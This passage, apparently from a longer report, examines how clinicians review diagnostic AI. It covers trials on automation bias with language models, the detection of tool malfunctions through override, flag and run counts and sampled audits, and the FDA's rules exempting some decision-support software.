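The first fact is wrong, because doctors usually count a temperature as a fever only from 38 °C. A model made the same mistake in the trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). One of the doctors noticed, and the model's reply immediately acknowledged the error. Such mistakes are easy to find because the correct figure is in the record.

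The inference is much harder to check. A blood clot that has travelled to the lung can also cause breathlessness, sharp pain, raised white cells and a patch on the X-ray. Suppose the man's symptoms alone make pneumonia and a clot equally likely, the blood test and X-ray results together are three times as common with pneumonia, and recent major surgery is six times as common with a clot. If the findings are independent, the odds of pneumonia against a clot are 3 to 6, so the clot is twice as likely.

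The model's answer replaces that whole calculation with the words "taken together". The doctor could correct the fever, confirm every other fact and still accept the wrong diagnosis. The sentence with the faulty inference also reads as smoothly as the others. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident wording makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

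The answer mentions neither the clot nor the knee operation, so nothing in it would prompt the doctor to consider them. A CT scan with injected dye would show whether there is a clot, but a doctor orders that scan only after thinking of a clot.

Omissions like this appear to be the most common kind of serious error. Wu and colleagues tested language models and specialised clinical tools on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Experts had rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm they would do. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions.

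Asking the model again is an easy but partial check. Everett and colleagues saw the same case produce different diagnoses for different doctors, and Wu and colleagues found that changing irrelevant details made the advice worse. A different diagnosis on the second try gives the doctor reason to look harder, but the model may also repeat the same mistake.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations in addition to their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately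 put errors into three of the six recommendations.

| | All advice correct | Three of six wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 |
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages cover all six patients, including the three for whom both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the reasoning score on the other three fell to about 62%.

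The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the gap arose because bad advice misled the physicians and how much because they lacked good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a Spanish study, made a more useful comparison. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them.

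When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. The difference could be due to chance. But as with chest X-rays, doctors often made the same mistake as the software without seeing its suggestion, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right.

Overall, the doctors still did better with the assistant. They could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it. But they had no reference works in either condition, and the assistant's maker is among the study's listed affiliations.

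### A traffic light beside the answer

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their randomized trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

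One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a two-part behavioural nudge, a cue meant to change how people decide without restricting their choices. The first part showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to set the physicians' expectations. The second gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families.

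Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point difference between the groups in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and compared different things. The same physicians saw both the general warning and the traffic light, so the result doesn't show which had the larger effect.

The traffic light is promising because it takes the doctor almost no time and shows where to look. But it may work less well in practice than it did in the test. Researchers had planted the errors in otherwise sound advice, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than errors a model makes on its own. If all three judging models also missed the blood clot in the man with the new knee, the wrong diagnosis would get a green light.

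### When patients' recoveries contradict the software

A doctor who follows wrong advice might still learn from what happens to the patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using simple labels instead of written diagnoses. They showed 105 doctors 60 invented patients with an invented disease. They told the doctors that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and saw at once whether the patient recovered.

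The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness score was 50 on the study's scale from 0 to 100. The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and scored the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second.

A doctor who followed the labels would see results that seemed to confirm them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover and about 14 of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. The doctor would also leave only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug.

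But a lack of untreated patients can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so the correct score was 0. The doctors left almost two-thirds of the "barely sensitive" patients untreated and could see how often those patients recovered, yet scored the drug at 47 for that group.

The experiments were deliberately artificial. In practice, doctors know more about their patients than a label, and the doctors in the study may have assumed that someone had already validated the classification. The results still suggest that hospitals shouldn't rely on individual doctors to discover from their own patients that a tool is wrong.

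### Working separately, then comparing

Everett and colleagues had a doctor and a model each assess a case before comparing their views, in an attempt to get more from both. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors either to see the model's diagnoses first or, as a form of cognitive forcing, to write their own answer before seeing the model's. The model, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, then set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with arguments for and against each diagnosis.

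| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor with usual resources | 75% | |
| Doctor first, then model | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Model alone | 87% | |

Doctors clearly did better with the model than with their usual resources, whether they saw its answer before or after giving their own. The differences between the two orders, and between either order and the model alone, could be due to chance. Doctors who saw the model's answer first did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. When doctors answered first, their score on that part rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's answer, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

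The model's answers were less independent of the doctors' than Everett and colleagues intended. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model tended to repeat these despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's first diagnoses appeared in the model's answer 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% when the model did. Software could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer until the model has finished its own.

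The trial used the same cases as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial in which access to an ordinary language model did not significantly improve doctors' performance. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the better result. They may be right, but the doctors in their trial also had more experience with AI. Only 8% were first-time users, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

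### Reviewing an AI's consultation

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of g-AMIE, a system that takes a patient's history by text chat and is not supposed to give individual medical advice. The system then drafts a message to the patient and a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A primary care physician reviews both drafts alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks to speak to the patient.

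Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, and other clinicians carried out the same consultations under the same restrictions. The system's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for primary care physicians with little experience. Clinicians don't normally work under such restrictions, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates how well clinicians perform.

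Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits improved the list of diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Reviewers often shortened the notes, for example by removing the reasons for a diagnosis, so some of the lower ratings may reflect lost detail rather than a wrong diagnosis.

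The transcript lets the reviewing physician trace facts in the note to the patient's own words, but it doesn't contain answers to questions that the system never asked. On average, g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important for each scenario, though this was more than the clinicians covered. To learn about the rest, a reviewer would have to notice the missing questions and contact the patient.

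Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a related system on 100 real patients at a Boston clinic before their urgent care appointments. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The system's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. However, live supervision saves no physician time, and the study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

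### Can a reviewer make a good tool worse?

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that doctors will soon make some AI care worse by supervising it. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, covers cognitive tasks such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing tests. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at such a task, a doctor who corrects it will probably do more harm than good.

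The formula for checking in the section on chest X-rays shows how this could happen, once it allows for correct outputs that the doctor wrongly overturns. Let ω (omega) be the share of correct outputs that the doctor replaces with wrong ones. As before, p_a is the probability that the tool is right, φ is the share of its errors that the doctor catches, and p_w is the probability that the doctor then finds the right answer:

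accuracy after review = p_a · (1 − ω) + (1 − p_a) · φ · p_w

Suppose the doctor catches 40% of the tool's errors and corrects three-quarters of those, so review fixes 30% of all errors. If the tool is right 80% of the time, review adds 6 percentage points of accuracy, and the doctor can wrongly overturn up to 7.5% of correct answers before that gain disappears. If the tool is right 98% of the time, review adds only 0.6 points, and the doctor can overturn no more than about 0.6% of correct answers. As the tool improves, review by an equally skilled doctor can therefore start to reduce accuracy.

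The essay's main evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure the usual spread of scores:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
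| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Two of the tasks illustrate the pattern. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. People identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

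The meta-analysis covers many fields besides medicine, and its experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of the research on language models in diagnosis. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) relies mainly on this meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone, or than whichever of the two did better alone. This suggests that the doctors added nothing on average, which is a weaker claim than saying they made results worse.

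Some of the comparisons between doctors and AI also put the doctors at a disadvantage. Medical Economics reports that a Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as accurately as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The essay does acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations.

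### What a written case leaves out

A written case usually contains the facts needed for the diagnosis, but a doctor has to get them from the patient. The man with the new knee might have a swollen calf that he hasn't mentioned and nobody has recorded. A doctor who finds it while examining him adds evidence the model never had, much as the clinical history helped radiologists when a second opinion on the image did not. A reviewer who only reads the model's text can't find that evidence.

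In the Boston study, independent raters judged the doctors' diagnoses and the AI's to be about equally good, although the doctors had access to their patients and had seen the AI's conversations with them. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than the AI's. Brodeur and colleagues didn't test how much the physical examination contributed.

Sumant Ranji, a co-author of the NOHARM study, objects more broadly in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better diagnoses or closer adherence to guidelines don't always make patients healthier. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, where a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The clinicians in that trial worked with the model, so it doesn't show how patients would do with AI alone. But the result is a good reason to measure patients' health before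 removing the doctor.

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many patients may well prefer a doctor, but that preference doesn't show which would treat them more accurately.

### Rare but severe errors

A model can be more accurate than a doctor overall and still make more dangerous mistakes. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 diagnoses, ten of them life-threatening, and a doctor makes 100 errors in the same number of diagnoses, five of them life-threatening. The doctor's review of the model's work would help only if the doctor caught some of the model's ten life-threatening errors, and omissions are the hardest errors to catch in a written answer.

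Wu and colleagues asked 101 American generalist physicians to write plans for cases from their benchmark, with and without AI, and took severity into account when scoring them. The physicians did better with AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out good suggestions that the model had made.

The physicians also contributed useful actions that the model had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that plans including the omitted AI suggestions would have outperformed both the physicians and the model. This suggests that doctors could add to a good tool's answer but be more cautious about deleting from it. But an unnecessary test can do harm, so adding everything isn't always safe.

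### Could reviewers get better?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the meta-analysis is too pessimistic because most of its participants had no chance to learn. Only 10 of its 74 papers included conditions in which people found out whether their answers were right. With this feedback, human–AI pairs outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.12 standard deviations. Without it, they did 0.17 worse, but both figures are uncertain.

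The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its answers. Pairs then did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. People may need to see many explanations turn out right or wrong before they can tell which ones to trust. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

The doctors in the drug experiments got feedback after every patient and still didn't learn that the labels were wrong. That feedback was harder to use than a final diagnosis, because a single recovery didn't show whether the drug had worked. But feedback on real diagnoses is often slow. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, waited eight weeks before taking the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. A hospital could collect these diagnoses and show doctors where the model had been wrong, but by then few doctors would remember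 their own reasoning.

Hospitals could also combine separate diagnoses instead of giving one doctor the power to overrule the model. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several doctors and several models were the most accurate, because people and models tended to make different errors. Adding even one model to a group of doctors helped substantially. A hospital could get a model's diagnosis at little expense, but each doctor would have to work through the case, so the method would take much more of doctors' time than having one doctor read one answer.

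## Heart sounds: noticing that the tool itself has failed

A doctor reviewing an output is looking for an error in one patient's result. But a tool can also stop working properly, perhaps after a software update or a change of scanner, and start making errors more often. A single wrong result doesn't reveal this, because a good tool is sometimes wrong too. The failure shows only in the error rate across many patients.

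Suppose a doctor and a tool each sort heart sounds into normal and abnormal. The doctor is right 80% of the time and the tool 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 26 patients in 100. If the tool's accuracy falls to 80%, they will disagree about 32. A doctor who sees 20 patients a week will then have about six disagreements instead of five, a difference nobody would notice. A hospital with 2,000 patients will have about 640 instead of 520, a far larger increase than chance could explain.

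The disagreements also mislead the doctor about whether the tool is at fault. While the tool works well, it is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements. A doctor who has learned this will tend to blame themselves when disagreements become more frequent.

### An AI that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested whether physicians notice when a diagnostic tool is failing. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 more experienced doctors. They listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI recommended an answer for every recording, and the researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation.

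The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand to control the error rate. They divided the recordings into four blocks of ten and made the recommendations less accurate from one block to the next. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

| Block | AI right | Physicians right, with the AI |
|---|---|---|
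| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | More than the AI, less than unaided |
| 3 | 50% | More than the AI, less than unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

The recordings didn't get harder. Half the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly from block to block. Even in the first block, when the AI was working well, the physicians would have done better by copying it.

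In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so physicians could be right only by rejecting its recommendation. Their 58.3% accuracy is therefore also the rate at which they detected its errors. They accepted about four in ten of its wrong recommendations.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

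Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output also became less confident in their first answers, although the accuracy of those answers held up. Their confidence in themselves fell earlier than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgment when they disagreed with the AI. They offer this explanation tentatively because they had not set out to test it.

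The experiment was artificial in ways that could matter. The AI's accuracy fell quickly and never recovered, whereas a real fault may be slight or come and go. All participants heard the blocks in the same order, with no patient in front of them. Schlicker and colleagues also can't say how much of the result in the last block came from the mismatched displays. Physicians gave their first answers in that block with the same displays on the screen, and those answers suggest that the mismatch alone did little harm. On a ward, fatigue and time pressure would probably make a failing tool harder to notice, but a later ultrasound sometimes shows doctors that the tool was wrong.

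### Does it help to judge first?

Some participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing, and could then revise their classification. Schlicker and colleagues expected them to catch more errors than the participants who saw the AI's answer first. The judge-first group did no better overall, and did worse in the last block, with 52.1% right against 64.6%. That gap comes from ten recordings and 24 people in each group, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But people in the judge-first group clearly gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's.

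Specialists in an earlier experiment rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start. The other eight recorded their own first, then saw the AI's and changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, although the AI had disagreed with them far more often.

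| | AI shown from the start | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Right when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per film | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The two rows on accuracy cover only findings that radiologists usually agree about, where the reference standard is most reliable. Judging first seems to have made the radiologists slightly more resistant to bad advice and slightly less open to good advice, though differences this small could be due to chance. Since the AI was right 94% of the time overall, and more accurate than the radiologists, their resistance to its advice brought no overall gain. The experiment found no slowdown from judging first, but radiologists' speeds varied so much that it could have missed a moderate one.

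The two experiments may have had different results because of who took part. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their ordinary work. Nearly half of the people listening to heart sounds had no professional experience, and they had just learned how accurate the AI was. People probably keep their first answer if they are sure of it and give it up if they are not, with little regard to whether the tool is working.

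Other evidence on deference is also mixed. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations* found that making their own judgment first did protect trainee teachers from misleading AI advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reader was wrong, radiologists reading the mammograms second had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that first reader was an AI rather than a person. But the AI raised more false alarms than human first readers, so final decisions were less accurate when it read first (80.8% against 85.0%).

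### Failures that begin with the input

A tool can fail without any change to its software if it receives images unlike those it learned from. In ultrasound, those images depend largely on the person holding the probe. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (2025), Edström, Makouei and colleagues measured this effect by having 20 operators scan the same five patients. Each patient had a lump in the thyroid (a gland in the neck), and one of the five lumps was cancer.

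The operators used Samsung's S-Detect, which is built into the ultrasound machine. The operator moves the probe over the neck, freezes the frame that seems to show the lump best and marks the region to analyse. S-Detect then measures and describes the lump and labels it "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". Changing the angle, pressure or frame gives the software a different picture of the same lump.

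S-Detect was right in 71.3% of scans on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, or two to five of the five patients, depending on who was scanning. It labelled two of the benign lumps correctly for every operator, so its accuracy never fell below 40%. The variation came from the other three, especially the cancer, which it identified in only 15% of scans, and one benign lump, which it labelled correctly in 55%.

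S-Detect was no more accurate when the operator was more skilled. Expert observers rated the senior doctors' scanning technique 4.3 out of 5 and the medical students' 2.6, yet S-Detect was right in 72% of the senior doctors' scans and 74% of the students'. The trial had only five patients, so it can't show how accurate S-Detect is in general, but it does show that accuracy measured on images chosen by experts may not hold for the images a particular clinic produces.

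The operators also did not correct for the tool's errors. They decided whether each patient needed a biopsy, once before seeing the label and again after, and changed their decision in 11 of the 90 cases that could be scored. Judged against a panel of experts, seven of those changes went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Students or first-year doctors made ten of the 11 changes.

An operator who doubts a label could freeze another frame and run S-Detect again. If the label changes, it is unreliable. But a second frame would probably not have corrected the label for the patient with cancer, since most operators' frames produced the same wrong one.

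New equipment can change the software's input for a whole hospital at once. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography software on past British examinations. The software would have recalled 6.3% of women examined on an older model of one manufacturer's mammography machine and 10.9% of those examined on a newer model. A radiologist who read a few of the extra false alarms would have no reason to connect them with the new machine.

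### Counting overrides, flags and runs

Hospitals can look for such failures in figures that no single doctor sees. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to notice a malfunction, and so may need to share accountability for it.

The override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians reject, would have exposed the failure that most participants in the heart-sound experiment missed. The published accuracy figures imply that the physicians rejected between 9% and 29% of the AI's recommendations in the first block. They rejected 58% in the last block, so the rate at least doubled, but only six physicians volunteered that anything had changed.

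A milder failure might not show up in the override rate, because clinicians who follow wrong advice don't override it. Recording their judgment before they see the output gives a better signal. In the judge-first group, accuracy before seeing the AI stayed roughly steady, so disagreement between those first answers and the AI would have risen more sharply than the override rate. This is a reason to make clinicians judge first (cognitive forcing), at least on a sample of cases, even if it doesn't help the individual doctor. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) recommends keeping the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can also count how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one.

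A falling override rate is harder to interpret. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray programs at two British hospital groups. At one hospital group, the rate at which four junior radiologists accepted the AI's output rose with each session, from about 71% to 83% over ten sessions, according to the study's model. Without a reference standard, the researchers couldn't tell whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was reliable or had stopped checking it. The study lists Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform, among its affiliations.

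The flag rate, the share of patients the tool marks as suspicious, doesn't depend on clinicians. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had chosen its threshold using mammograms from 2016. After about two weeks in 2023, the software was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

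Hospitals can separate a real shift from ordinary variation with statistical process control, a method borrowed from manufacturing. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes it as setting limits around a normal range. Luis and colleagues used a version that keeps a running total. Suppose a program normally reports a certain finding on 10% of films, and the hospital wants to know whether the odds have doubled, which would raise the rate to about 18%. Each film with the finding adds 0.60 to the total, and each film without it subtracts 0.10. Over 100 films, the total falls by about 3 if nothing has changed and rises by about 3 if the odds have doubled. An alarm sounds when the total crosses a limit that a stable program would rarely reach.

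Tracking the flag rate quickly reveals a surge of false alarms but can miss a loss of sensitivity. In the earlier screening example, software flagged 500 of 10,000 women, including 54 of the 60 with cancer. If it began to miss half of the cancers and nothing else changed, it would flag 476 women, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The rate can also change while the software is working properly, such as when pneumonia becomes more common in winter.

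Even a simple count of how often a program runs can reveal a failure. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 programs that together run more than 10,000 times a week. For two of them, the weekly count dropped to zero. In one case, staff had changed the label on a type of brain scan, so the system stopped sending those scans to the program. Before the clinic began systematic monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from the radiologists who were waiting for them.

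Radiologists notice when an expected measurement doesn't arrive, but a missing alarm can go unnoticed because nobody was expecting one. Philips runs a home heart-monitoring service in which technicians review possible rhythm disturbances flagged by software. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, some of these events never reached a technician between July 2022 and July 2024, including episodes of ventricular tachycardia and long pauses in the heartbeat. The agency knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem. Its recall record gives the cause as an analysis step that had been disabled.

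A doctor who received a report with no dangerous rhythm on it could not tell that one was missing. A weekly total might not have looked alarming either, because only some events were lost. Checking that a technician had reviewed every event the software flagged would have been more reliable.

### Planting known errors

A hospital can measure the detection rate directly by adding test cases to a clinician's real work, each with a known answer and a wrong output from the machine. Airport security staff face a similar test when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A screening programme could insert old mammograms with a confirmed cancer and no mark from the software, then count how many the radiologists find.

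The number of planted errors limits how precisely the hospital can estimate the share each radiologist catches. If a radiologist catches 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. With 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. Planting 100 errors for one radiologist without crowding out real patients would take a long time, so the method works better for a whole department.

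Planted errors can show whether clinicians are still checking, but not whether the tool has got worse, because the hospital wrote those errors itself. They may also be easier to spot than the tool's real errors, which would make the detection rate look too high. In screening, readers search harder when cancer is more common, so frequent planting makes them search harder too. That may be good for patients, but the department then performs better during the test than it otherwise would. Staff also have to make sure a planted result never enters a real patient's record.

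### Re-reading a random sample

When software clears patients without a human reader, nobody can detect its failures by counting how often clinicians override it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection of the films the software called normal. It warns against relying on reports of harm, because staff report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

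Such a sampled audit can find errors that neither the flag rate nor the clinicians reveal, but it needs many cases when errors are rare. If the software misses disease in a share p of the patients it clears, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no miss is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean audit leaves plausible:

upper limit for p ≈ 3 / n

For example, if the true miss rate were 1%, only about one in 20 audits of 300 cases would find no misses. So 300 cases with no misses rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

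| Cases re-read, no misses found | Miss rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above 10% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 4,750 | Above 0.063%, or 6 in 9,500 |

The last row is the screening example, in which the software missed six cancers among the 9,500 women it didn't flag. At 50 examinations an hour, re-reading 4,750 takes 95 hours, half the time needed for all 9,500. If the programme only wants to know about those 9,500 women, re-reading about 3,730 is enough, because each examination it re-reads leaves fewer that could contain a missed cancer. The 4,750 figure applies to the software's miss rate in general, including among future patients.

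These figures assume a re-reader who never overlooks anything. If the radiologist finds only 80% of the missed cases, 300 clean readings rule out a rate above 1.25% instead of 1%. Finding one miss in 300 also weakens the result, leaving rates up to about 1.6% plausible. And if the software misses six cancers in 9,500 examinations, an audit of 4,750 will probably find about three of them rather than none.

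An audit is much better at detecting a breakdown than at confirming excellent performance. If the software began to miss half of the 60 cancers, the unflagged examinations would contain 30 of them. A random sample of about 950 unflagged examinations would take 19 hours to read and have a 95% chance of including at least one of those cancers. Finding one would be a reason to re-read more examinations, but it wouldn't prove a breakdown, since working software also misses a few.

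Hospitals can find more misses for the same effort by re-reading the cases that the software almost flagged. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists found cancer far more often in examinations with a score of 8 or 9 than in those with a lower score. But a fault may give cancers very low scores, and an audit of only the almost-flagged cases would exclude them. Hospitals can still estimate the overall miss rate if they sample both almost-flagged and low-scoring cases and weight the results by the size of each group.

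### Withholding output on unsuitable inputs

The other methods find a problem after the tool has produced its results. Abstention, in which software gives no result for an input it isn't suited to, can prevent some errors. Li and Wang recommend it for thyroid software, together with a check of image quality and a way to reach an expert.

Some of the rules can be simple. At the Mayo Clinic, a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on scans from a new type of CT scanner. It could run for more than an hour before it stopped, while specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to produce the outlines without it. Cook and colleagues traced the failures to very large images and very thin slices, and the team stopped sending such scans to the program. They found this pattern only by looking at a year's failures together, because each one had seemed different when staff reported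 it.

Software can also look for unusual images without a fixed rule. Luis and colleagues used a neural network to convert each of 898 chest X-rays into a set of numbers, then used a statistical test to pick out the 78 furthest from the rest. About 90% of those had something unusual, such as a badly positioned patient or an implanted device. They did not test whether the AI made more mistakes on these films, so the study doesn't show how many errors abstention would have prevented.

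When the software withholds a result, the clinician has to make the diagnosis unaided. The display has to make that clear, since some clinicians in the Michigan experiment apparently took a withheld prediction as reassurance. A hospital can also track how often its software withholds results. A sudden rise suggests that the images have changed, even if nobody yet knows whether the software's accuracy has changed too.

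Abstention does little to prevent errors on images that look ordinary. In the thyroid trial, all nine senior doctors scored at least 4 out of 5 for their scanning technique, yet S-Detect failed to identify the cancer for most of them. An image-quality check would probably have accepted those scans.

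## Law: what regulators and courts expect of the reviewing clinician

American and European law both rely on clinicians to catch diagnostic tools' errors. In the United States, some software avoids medical-device regulation partly because a doctor can review its advice. The European Union will require makers of most diagnostic AI to design it so that people can oversee it. When an error harms a patient, a court may ask why the doctor accepted or rejected the tool's answer.

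### The American exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't have to show the FDA that it works before they sell it. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as an ECG.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, written reports and treatment guidelines.
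3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The agency explains how it reads these criteria in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old. To make independent review possible, it recommends that makers disclose:

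- what the software is for, and which professionals and patients it suits
- which data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
- how the developers built and tested it, in plain language, including whose data they used and what the validation studies found
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The guidance isn't binding, and a maker can enable review in some other way.

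Software for urgent decisions can't meet the review criterion, however much its maker discloses. The FDA reasons that a hurried clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that time pressure worsens automation bias. Software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore avoid device regulation, but it is a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

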